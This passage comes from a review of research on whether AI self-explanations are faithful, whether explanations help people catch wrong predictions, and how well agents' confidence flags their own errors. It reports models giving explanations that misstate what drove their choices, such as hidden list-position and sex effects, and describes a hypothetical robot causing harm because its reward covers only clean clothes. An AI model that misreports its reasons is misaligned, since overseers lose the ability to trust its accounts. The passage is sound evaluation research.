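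After reading the explanation, all five observers predicted wrongly for 5 to 15% of pairs, depending on the model. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading. That label is a little strong, because their count doesn't exclude pairs that the observers would have predicted wrongly even without the explanation. Some of these pairs may just have been hard to predict.

One case involved a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. It could continue into a concrete barrier and kill four men inside the car, or swerve and kill four women who were crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue. It explained that staying on course is generally better than swerving, and that the car should not deliberately hit pedestrians when it could hit a barrier. The experimenters then swapped the sexes and changed nothing else. GPT-5.2 now chose to swerve and kill the four men on the crossing.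 Claude Opus 4.5 appealed to a similar principle of inaction and then made the same two choices.

Anyone who believed the stated principle would have predicted the wrong choice. The reversal suggests that the victims' sex mattered and the explanation left it out, but each model answered each version only once, so the switch may have been due to chance, as some may have been in the planted-hint tests. In another dilemma with equal numbers of deaths, GPT-5.2 described its choice as arbitrary. Repeated runs of both versions would show whether the reversal was systematic.

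Hidden social bias does not seem to explain most of the misleading cases. On the income questions, changing a person's race, sex or age did not make a misleading explanation more likely. On the cancer questions, changing whether the patient had received radiation therapy made a misleading explanation 1.83 times as likely. Models apparently have trouble describing how they use some ordinary medical facts. In one of the exceptions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married executive earned more than $50,000, citing mainly her job, but reversed its answer when she was Black and divorced. Its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Because both changed, it is unclear which of them mattered.

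### Explanations written by another model

If a model's explanation draws on knowledge of its own workings, it should help an observer predict the model's other decisions better than an explanation written by a different model. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2 stressed her short time at the company, while Sonnet stressed her low pay for her age and education. When the employee was changed to have been there longer and to have a postgraduate degree, GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, and Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five observers predicted both models' new answers correctly from the models' own explanations and incorrectly when the explanations were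 swapped.

On average, the difference was much smaller. NSG was 30 to 36% with a model's own explanations and 28 to 33% with another model's. The advantage was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points in every family and was statistically reliable. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But roughly nine-tenths of the benefit remained when the explanation came from a model without that knowledge. A positive NSG is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is faithful.

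Part of the benefit may come from correcting observers' tendency to assume that changing a question will change the model's answer. Without explanations, when the model kept its answer, they wrongly predicted a change 17 to 39% of the time, depending on the observer. With explanations, the figure fell to 12 to 20%. A sensible account of the case from any source might have the same effect.

### Testing behaviour found in real conversations

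With tables of patients or employees, the tester knows in advance which features can matter. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a system for cases where the relevant features are less clear. It searches for unexpected behaviour and then tests possible causes.

The target model first answers thousands of prompts, 30 times each. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. A stronger model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers, flags behaviour that is surprising and fairly frequent, and writes a yes-or-no question for deciding whether an answer shows that behaviour. An agent then edits the prompt in ways that might remove the cause, has the target model answer each edited prompt another 30 times, and compares how often the behaviour occurs.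 A separate judge checks whether the experiments support the proposed explanation. An investigation costs one or two dollars.

In one conversation, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain some animation code that included this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

Here "random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and "floor" rounds down. With the values 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 runs, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the two parameters "a" and "b". With the names "upper" and "lower", it made the error about 57% of the time. With a code comment describing what each parameter did, the error rate was still 73%. Gemma evidently relied on what the names suggested instead of the arithmetic.

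CHIVE can also find unfaithful reasoning without the hints planted in the earlier experiments. Qwen3-8B had to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 runs, and its chain of thought attributed the choice to the show's popularity. The show was first on the list, and when the agent moved it to the end, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 runs.

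### Three tools that read the model's activations

Each CHIVE experiment can be used to ask an observer whether an edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as a true case if it had changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as a false case if it had changed the rate by at most 15. They then checked whether interpretability tools helped an observer tell the two apart.

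The three tools all read activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. An activation oracle is a second model that answers questions about those numbers. A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of the activation at a chosen token. The third tool, the sparse autoencoder, also appeared in the randomisation tests.

None of the tools improved the observer's predictions. The observer, Claude Opus 4.8, judged 1,294 edits to prompts for Gemma-3-27B. Without tools, it gave a true case a higher probability than a false one 81.4% of the time, where 50% is chance. With tools, it did so between 80.8% and 81.2% of the time. GPT-5.5 also did no better with the tools, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 79.3% to 65.4% when it used the natural-language autoencoder.

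The tools usually detected both the edited feature and the resulting behaviour, but not the connection between them. Among 479 edits that changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link for three. Without that link, the observer predicted more often that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that did not.

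Similar tools had helped in earlier studies in which auditors had to find a hidden quirk that researchers had trained into a model. Karvonen and colleagues think such quirks are easier to spot because they show up as concepts that appear nowhere in the prompt. But in the randomNum case, the cause was already visible. Their result covers only tools that read a model's activations. They excluded tools that alter activations because using one would come close to running the experiment whose result the observer has to predict.

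### Training models to predict their own behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues also asked models to explain their own unexpected behaviour. Explanations from two untrained Qwen models did not help any of five observers, which ranged from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers then trained the models on CHIVE's reports. The new explanations helped the weakest observers, but the strongest ones predicted worse with them than they would have from the conversation alone. Training had taught the models to name specific causes confidently, but those causes were often wrong.

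Training worked better when the model only had to answer yes or no. After responding, the model received a proposed edit and predicted whether the edit would change its behaviour. Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B each learned from about 40,000 such questions. On new conversations, both came close to the accuracy of Opus 4.8, which made its predictions from the same text as an outside observer.

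The skill partly carried over to planted hints, which were not in the training data. In one test, a user described a quarrel and added an opinion about who was at fault. Before training, Qwen3-8B always predicted that removing the opinion would change its verdict. After training, it predicted a change in 82% of the cases where the verdict did change and 9% of those where it did not. The larger model never wrongly predicted a change, but it correctly predicted only 11% of the changes that did occur.

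The evidence suggests that this is ordinary learning from examples rather than growing self-knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the data about Qwen3-8B, and it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. The reverse experiment gave the same result. It is unclear why Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage when Karvonen and colleagues found none. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such advantages may be fragile, or may need more training data to appear when behaviour is this varied.

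### Why the two studies may disagree

Mayne and colleagues found that explanations helped observers, while Karvonen and colleagues found no benefit from the explanations of untrained models. Both studies included Qwen3-8B, so the choice of model alone does not explain the difference. Qwen3-8B had an NSG of 29% on Mayne's tabular questions but gave observers no benefit on Karvonen's real conversations, although its reasoning mode was off for the conversations.

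The observers differed too. Karvonen and colleagues included some much stronger ones, and the results of Mayne and colleagues show that stronger observers gain less:

| Observer | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG (calculated from the accuracies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 33% |
| gemma-3-27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 36% |
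| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 23% |

NSG is meant to account for a higher starting accuracy, but the two best observers still gained less. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found the same pattern with yes-or-no general-knowledge questions. Explanations raised a weaker language model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15.

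Observer strength cannot be the whole answer, though. In the CHIVE study, the untrained models' explanations did not help even Gemma-3-12B, which is smaller than any of the Gemma or Qwen observers that gained so much on the tables.

The type of question probably matters more, as Karvonen and colleagues suggest. A table has about ten features, the explanation lists the important ones, and the changed question alters one or two of them. A real conversation may run to a thousand words, any of which could have caused the behaviour. CHIVE also selects for surprising behaviour, so it collects the cases where an ordinary account of the model's reasons is most likely to fail. A small result from Mayne and colleagues fits this view. On questions about social stereotypes, which were written as prose instead of drawn from a table, NSG was 9% for Qwen3-32B and 3% for Gemma-3-27B. But those questions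 also concern a sensitive subject, which may have lowered NSG, as it may have on the self-driving dilemmas.

High NSG on tables is therefore decent evidence that a model's explanations will help with similar structured decisions, such as routine risk assessments. It is only weak evidence that the model can explain a strange error midway through a long conversation.

### Observers that bypass the explanation

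Language models are cheap to use as observers, but they may know enough about the task to predict well without using the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* with text classifiers, such as one that classifies short biographies by occupation. Their observers could study examples of a classifier's decisions, with or without explanations, before predicting its decisions on new texts.

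The classifier had labelled half of the new texts correctly and half incorrectly, so an observer who always gave the correct occupation would agree with it 50% of the time. On several datasets, observers who had seen only a description of the task and the names of the categories agreed with the classifier more than 70% of the time. To reach 70%, they must have matched at least 40% of its mistakes, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. They had no information about this classifier, so presumably the same texts misled both the observers and the classifier.

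Adding explanations changed few predictions. The average gains were small, and one of the four observers, Llama-3.1-8B, showed none. The quality of the explanation could also make surprisingly little difference. One method explained the category "dentist" with terms such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", and another used "Scholarship" and "Professor", yet observers scored 71.2% with either method on the set of biographies that included dentists. Telling the observer to simulate the classifier generally lowered the score.

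A possible remedy is to replace the category names with labels such as "Class_0", so that the observer cannot just solve the task. But then an explanation can score well by revealing what the labels stand for. Poché and colleagues showed this with a deliberately useless method that "explained" each decision by naming the category and beat every real method they compared it with.

They do not claim that observers ignore explanations altogether. The gains were clearest when the task was hard, such as telling annoyance from anger, and the observers had at most 15 billion parameters and did no step-by-step reasoning. Their objection most weakens studies that report only accuracy with explanations. NSG subtracts the accuracy without them, so an observer who never used the explanation would score about zero. If observers bypass a good explanation, the test can miss its value, but bypassing alone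 cannot produce the gains that Mayne and colleagues measured.

It could make a null result misleading, which matters for CHIVE. But the observers in CHIVE did respond to the tools. Each tool changed the observer's verdict on 8% to 16% of edits, and the helpful and harmful changes roughly cancelled out.

Poché and colleagues recommend testing more cases where the system was wrong, using several observers, and including a method that only leaks the labels. They also recommend hard or novel tasks, where general knowledge helps the observer less.

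### Human observers

Human observers are slower and more expensive than language models, but explanations are usually meant for people. People also have not learned from the same text as the system, so they are less likely to share its mistakes for the same reasons. A person might still learn something new from an explanation that repeats what another language model would have assumed.

Hong and Roth ran their test with people as well as language models. They took 50 questions that GPT-4 had answered and wrote seven follow-up questions for each. They told participants that a "robot" had answered the first question, and asked them to predict its answer to the follow-up instead of giving their own. Participants then made predictions while they could see the robot's explanation. Explanations improved the participants' accuracy, as they had for the language models.

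Participants also rated their confidence and wrote a sentence or two about how they had reached each prediction. Researchers can use these notes to check whether someone used the explanation or just answered from general knowledge, which they couldn't tell from accuracy alone. Hong and Roth read the notes as support for the view that explanations helped people predict more accurately.

How much the explanation helped depended on how Hong and Roth had altered the question. Of the language-model observers, the weaker one often gained most when a key word was replaced with a near-synonym, while the stronger one gained more when "some" was changed to "all". Adding background facts to the question left the stronger observer with less to learn from the explanation, because those facts had already raised its accuracy without the explanation to 63%, compared with 41% for the weaker observer. Since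 the questions were yes-or-no, a score of 41% suggests that the weaker observer sometimes declined to guess and that Hong and Roth counted this as a failure. If so, part of its improvement may have come from answering more often.

The human study used explanations only from GPT-4, a model first released in 2023. The explanation always came in the second phase, so some of the improvement could come from seeing the question again. A control group that saw the question twice without an explanation would separate the two effects.

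## Experiments with people: do explanations help users catch wrong predictions?

People can predict a system's decision without noticing that it is wrong. Hong and Roth's participants did not have to say whether the model's answers were true, whereas a doctor who receives a sepsis alert has to decide whether to believe it.

Experiments that test whether explanations help users catch wrong predictions usually compare the decisions people make alone, with the system's prediction, and with both the prediction and an explanation. The experimenters know the right answers and make sure that some of the predictions are wrong.

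### Overreliance and underreliance

Overreliance means accepting wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting right advice:

overreliance = wrong predictions accepted / all wrong predictions

underreliance = right predictions rejected / all right predictions

Suppose doctors judge 100 yes-or-no predictions, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. These figures are invented:

| What the doctors see | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Underreliance | Overreliance | Correct decisions |
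|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 60 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 25% | 40% | 72 |
| Prediction and explanation | 72 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 10% | 60% | 80 |

With the explanation, the doctors make eight more correct decisions overall but catch only 8 of the 20 wrong predictions, down from 12. If half of the predictions had been wrong, and the doctors had accepted right and wrong predictions at the same rates as before, the explanation would have lowered the share of correct decisions from 67.5% to 65%. A trial that reports only overall accuracy can therefore make the same explanation look helpful or harmful, depending on how many wrong predictions the experimenter included.

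*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) found that explanations improved accuracy, but all the advice participants saw was correct. Anything that made them agree more often would therefore have raised their scores, a limitation the paper acknowledges.

Experiments also need a condition in which people decide without the AI, because someone who accepts a wrong prediction might have made the same mistake alone. Comparing decisions made with and without the prediction shows how much harm the advice did.

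### When people and the AI are about equally good

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found another weakness in earlier trials. The AI was usually much more accurate than the people it advised. In one trial, people sorted genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with 51% accuracy on their own and 75% with the AI's advice, while the AI alone was 87% accurate. An explanation that merely persuaded people to agree with the AI would have looked helpful there, although letting the AI decide alone would have worked better.

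The researchers therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online and, after screening, had about 100 in each condition. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Participants judging reviews earned an extra bonus only for 90% accuracy or higher, so they couldn't get it by copying the AI.

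On all three tasks, people with AI advice did better than either people or the AI alone. On beer reviews, unaided people scored 82%, while people who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence scored 89%. People scored 88% when the words that had most influenced the AI were highlighted. On all three tasks, people given explanations, including those written by human experts, did not do significantly better than people shown the AI's confidence.

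On the beer reviews and LSAT questions, highlighting or arguing for the AI's top answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which this average does not show.

Bansal and colleagues tried to fix this by also giving arguments for the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often on those items, but their overall accuracy did not improve. On each set of reviews, seven of the AI's eight mistakes were among the 25 low-confidence recommendations, but the other 18 were right. Making people more doubtful of all 25 could therefore lead them to reject correct recommendations as well as wrong ones.

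### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

In a randomised trial published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. The clinicians read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had made systematically biased. About half the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

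Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, explanations recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the loss, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They might have recovered more than half of the loss, so the trial does not prove that they were useless. But clinicians who saw them still did clearly worse than they had with no AI.

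This result is more troubling because, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations openly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. They were faithful in that respect. A clinician still had to recognise that bone density was irrelevant, infer that the prediction was unreliable, and make the diagnosis without it. The trial used written cases, so it measured diagnoses and not harm to patients, which hospital audits would need to assess.

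### Explanations from language models

Language models usually give supporting details with their answers, even when users don't ask for them. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was correct, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with clickable sources. Explanations made people more likely to rely on both correct and incorrect answers. Sources increased reliance on correct answers less than explanations did, but reduced reliance on incorrect ones.

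People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, even compared with a wrong answer that had no explanation. This evidence is weaker because Kim and colleagues used contradictions that arose naturally, and only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained one. Something else about those three questions may have made people suspicious.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared several kinds of explanation. Their participants were high-school graduates, who judged answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to problems from a demanding Indian engineering entrance exam. The researchers expected participants to follow the explanations but not to be able to solve most of the problems. Each of the five groups had 25 people, and each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones.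 Overreliance and underreliance follow from the published acceptance rates:

| What participants saw with the answer | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.2% | 39.6% |
| The model's full reasoning | 54.0% | 25.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 51.0% | 34.0% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 58.0% | 26.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 46.9% | 32.3% |

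In an experiment by Palod and colleagues, seeing the full reasoning raised participants' acceptance of right answers by nearly 15 points and left their acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. These participants judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same share as those who saw arguments on both sides. For full reasoning, these results don't support the paper's conclusion that reasoning traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

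The argument for the answer fits their conclusion better, since it raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Arguments on both sides led to the least overreliance, so they are the best choice when accepting a wrong answer is especially harmful. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance could easily produce a seven-point difference from the group that saw no explanation.

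### Combining the trials

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled trials from 27 articles. AI predictions with explanations improved accuracy by 0.52 standard deviations over no help, but by only 0.09 over AI predictions alone. Among the beer-review participants who saw the AI's confidence, one standard deviation was five percentage points, so a gain of 0.09 standard deviations would have been about half a percentage point.

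Even that may be too high, because the effect was 0.28 in the trials with the highest risk of bias but 0.05 and not statistically significant in those with the lowest. Haag found no significant difference between explanations that list influential features, show similar cases, or describe what would have changed the prediction.

Results from specialists look similar. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions, and to 88.5% when the researchers added explanations. The second increase was not statistically significant. Since the surgeons went through the conditions in sequence, practice may account for some of the improvement.

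Haag's analysis measures only overall accuracy. An average effect near zero could mean that people ignore explanations, or that explanations help when predictions are right about as much as they hurt when predictions are wrong. Bansal and colleagues showed that the second can happen in experiments with beer reviews and LSAT questions. The newer experiments on language models broadly confirm that explanations can persuade people to accept wrong answers, but also suggest that sources and counterarguments may reduce the problem.

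### Why a faithful explanation may not help

Checking an explanation takes time. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (2023) reports signs that participants rushed its questionnaire, and suggests that some professionals need a lot of time to understand a model. Bansal and colleagues coded a sample of participants' comments on how they had used the AI. Among those who had seen explanations, 42% mentioned using them, but only 5% described using them to check the AI's reasoning, while 9% used the highlighted words to skim the review faster. Skimming this way may be sensible, but it is unlikely to reveal an error in the part the reader skips.

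Users also need knowledge that the explanation does not supply. Suppose the sepsis tool from the earlier example does report the blood culture order. A doctor can discount the order if she realises that it reflects only a colleague's suspicion. Otherwise she may treat it as further evidence of sepsis, and the faithful explanation will have made her more confident in a false alert.

Palod and colleagues' results show how much prior knowledge matters. Among participants who saw no explanation, those who said they knew the solution judged 80% of answers correctly, compared with 47% for those who said they could not solve the problem. Explanations seemed to help the second group slightly, raising their accuracy to 59% with the full reasoning, 57% with arguments on both sides, and 51% with an argument for the answer alone.

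People may also treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. Kim and colleagues found that explanations made participants more confident in their own answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, participants rated the one-sided argument as the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer. They found it helpful 83% of the time, compared with 56.5% for DeepSeek-R1's actual reasoning. However, a different model had written the argument afterwards, so it was not a record of how DeepSeek-R1 reached the answer.

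When participants found the actual reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Some of those who found it unhelpful may have noticed that the reasoning was confused and rightly become suspicious. If so, tidying up a model's reasoning before showing it to users could remove a useful warning.

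The effect of explanations may also differ between users. Cau and Spano (2025) found that when the AI made wrong predictions with low confidence, explanations of individual predictions reduced overreliance among people with a low "need for cognition", who do not much enjoy effortful thinking, but increased it among people with a high need for cognition. I would have guessed the opposite, and I would want to see the result repeated before anyone designs a system around it.

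### When explanations did help

Explanations helped most when people could easily check them. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) took correct solutions by GPT-5 to school maths problems, factual questions and logic puzzles, and planted one error in some of them. The solutions averaged about four steps. When they appeared as plain step-by-step reasoning, participants found the faulty step 95.5% of the time and reported an error in 7.7% of sound solutions. When the model had set out a plan and then carried it out, participants found 57.1% of the errors and reported an error in 19.2% of sound solutions. Participants still preferred the planned format overall, by 26% to 22%.

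The study had only 50 participants, and each judged each format once in this task. The false-alarm rates match two people out of 26 for the plain format and five out of 26 for the planned one, a small difference. Participants also saw the same problem in all six formats, so seeing a correct version could help them find the error in another. Still, the 95.5% detection rate shows that people can use an explanation to catch a mistake when the steps are short and they know enough to check them. Lim and colleagues cite Fok and Weld, who argue that explanations help only when users can verify the answer, and Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that people verify only when the effort is low enough.

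The clickable sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment fit this account, because a link gives the user something to check besides the model's own argument. So do Bansal and colleagues' results on book reviews, where highlighting the evidence for the AI's answer improved people's accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most unaided people had judged those reviews correctly, so participants could often see the AI's mistake themselves. Bansal and colleagues suspect that seeing these obvious mistakes also led participants to rely on the AI less.

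Such learning requires people to find out when the AI was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 74 studies that compared people working with AI against the better of the person or the AI alone. When people received explanations but never learned the right answers, people working with AI did worse by 0.31 standard deviations. When they received both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, though the 95% interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48.

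Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback in any condition, and none varied it experimentally, so the difference may come from other features of those studies. Feedback also does not guarantee that explanations will help. Bansal and colleagues told participants after every review whether they had been right, and explanations still did no better overall than showing the AI's confidence.

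## Tests with known errors: confidence, diagnosis and recovery

Users would miss fewer wrong predictions if the system flagged them. Many systems already give a confidence level with each answer, which could serve as a flag. In the review experiments by Bansal and colleagues, someone who rechecked only the low-confidence recommendations could have found nearly all of the AI's mistakes.

When experimenters know which answers are wrong, they can measure how well a system's confidence distinguishes those answers from correct ones. They can also test whether the system can find the faulty step, diagnose its cause and repair it.

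### Scoring confidence

Take ten invented answers, seven right and three wrong, from a system that states one of three confidence levels:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers. The tester groups answers with similar confidence and weights each group by its size:

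ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group / all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

For these answers, ECE is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.17, or about 0.10, where zero is perfect. The result depends on how the answers are grouped. If the tester put all ten in one group, the average confidence would be 0.72 and the share of correct answers would be 0.70, so ECE would fall to 0.02.

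The Brier score is calculated without grouping answers. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A right answer at 0.9 confidence has a squared difference of (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and a wrong answer at 0.7 confidence has a squared difference of (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. The average for the ten answers is 0.146.

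AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how often right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, with 0.5 expected by chance. Seven right and three wrong answers make 21 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 16 pairs, lower confidence in one and equal confidence in four. Ties count half, so AUROC is (16 + 2)/21, or 0.86.

In selective prediction, a system may decline to answer. A risk-coverage curve plots the share of its answers that are wrong (risk) against the share of questions it answers (coverage). If the example system answers everything, its risk is 30%. If it answers only when its confidence is 0.7 or more, coverage falls to 70% and risk to one in seven, or 14%. At a threshold of 0.9, coverage is 40% and risk is zero. In a hospital, clinicians would handle the cases the system declined, so the curve shows how much extra work they would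 do for each reduction in error.

Now suppose a second system gives the same ten answers but always states a confidence of 0.7:

| Measure | Three confidence levels | Always 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.10 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.146 | 0.21 |
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Risk at 40% coverage | 0% | 30% on average |

The second system is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which three answers are wrong. It can therefore only abstain at random, which doesn't change the expected risk.

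### Confidence in language-model agents

Coding agents show the same problem in practice. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 programming tasks that typically required changes to several files. A second agent built on the same model then read each finished patch and estimated the chance that it worked:

| Model | Average estimate | Patches that worked | AUROC |
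|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The researchers easily corrected the calibration with Platt scaling, which fits a curve from stated confidence to observed success. This cut ECE for the GPT model from 0.42 to 0.01. But this rescaling does not change the patches' ranking, so AUROC stayed close to chance. A programmer would learn that about a third of the patches work, but not which ones.

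More information did not clearly improve the estimates. Those made before the agent wrote any code had slightly higher AUROCs (0.62, 0.53 and 0.64), although the differences could be due to chance. In one case, the agent gave itself a 45% chance of success because the task required knowing exact names inside the Chromium browser. After seeing a plausible patch, the reviewing agent raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed. Confidence usually fell while the GPT and Claude agents were working, but about as much in successful runs as in failed ones.

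Asking the reviewer to look for bugs lowered its estimates. The GPT model's estimates fell by about the same amount on patches that worked (0.11) and patches that failed (0.12). Claude's fell by 0.16 on failures and 0.08 on successes, which is more useful if it holds up in a larger test. Agreement between models was also unreliable. Before the work began, all three models agreed in 87% of cases on whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

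*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found overconfidence on five other benchmarks, where GPT-5.1's ECE ranged from 0.24 to 0.66. It also tested the common practice of scoring a whole run by multiplying the confidences of its steps. If every step has a confidence of 0.95, the product is 0.60 after ten steps and 0.21 after thirty. Long runs therefore get low scores whatever confidence the agent states, and they may also fail more often. When the researchers replaced the stated confidences with random numbers, the product could still help detect failures, though the effect was weaker on one benchmark and small on another. A study that reports a good AUROC for such a product needs this random-number control.

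In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) compared 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on GAIA's general-assistant tasks and on simulated airline customer service. Each agent rated its own confidence after finishing a task. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated. AUROC, which measures how well confidence ratings separate successes from failures, had generally improved on customer service but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse.

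Princeton's reliability tracker publishes these results, subtracting ECE and the Brier score from 1 so that higher is better. The top-ranked agent scores 0.93 for calibration and has an AUROC of 0.75, the best of the 15 agents on both measures. The most accurate agent succeeds on 80.0% of tasks but has an AUROC of only 0.54 and a Brier-based score of 0.81. If it had stated "80%" every time, its Brier score would have been 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16, giving it a higher Brier-based score of 0.84. The next two most accurate agents would also have scored higher by always stating their own success rates.

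These tests also depend on the answer key being correct. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Calibration improved on the smaller set, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the key is wrong.

### Surprise as an alarm

An agent with a world model has another possible alarm. It predicts the result of each action and then observes what happens, so it can measure the difference without an answer key. One measure is surprise:

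surprise = −ln(probability that the model gave to what happened)

Suppose a household robot predicts with 95% confidence that a drawer will open. Surprise is −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, if the drawer opens, and −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, if it stays shut. A designer could make the robot stop and ask for help whenever surprise exceeds 2. Some video anomaly detectors similarly flag frames that differ greatly from the predicted ones.

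This alarm detects unexpected events, many of which are harmless. A television showing random images would set it off repeatedly, even though the robot had made no mistake.

The alarm can also miss a harmful act that goes as predicted. Suppose the robot predicts with 95% confidence that a hot wash will shrink a wool jumper. It runs the wash anyway, because its scoring rule rewards only clean clothes, and the jumper shrinks. Surprise is 0.05, the same as for the drawer that opened, and a better world model would lower it further.

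In the robot-arm experiment by Alrasheed and colleagues, the arm failed in 59% of attempts at the most distant targets even when every prediction was exact, so an alarm based on prediction error would have missed all of those failures.

Repetition can also make surprise a weaker warning of error. Gumaan found that models became more likely to repeat a failed command once it was on record. At the probabilities he measured, the surprise of the repeated command would fall from 2.8 to 0.6.

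Active inference, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others, uses surprise to explain both perception and action. An active inference agent revises its beliefs to account for what it observes, and it favours plans with low expected free energy. In one standard form,

expected free energy = risk + ambiguity

Risk here means the divergence between the agent's predicted and preferred outcomes. The designer specifies the preferred outcomes by giving them high prior probability. Ambiguity is the uncertainty about observations that would remain even if the state of the world were known.

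Such an agent could in principle reject the hot wash, because a predicted outcome can be far from a preferred one, but only if the designer included intact jumpers among the preferences. If the preferences cover only clean clothes, the plan has low risk in this technical sense and the result causes no surprise.

The idea that active inference agents will catch their own harmful mistakes appears to be only a proposal so far. To test it, an experimenter would need to stage harmful acts that the agent predicts well, harmful acts that it predicts poorly, and harmless surprises, then count how often the agent flags a mistake in each group.

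### Asking a model to check its answer

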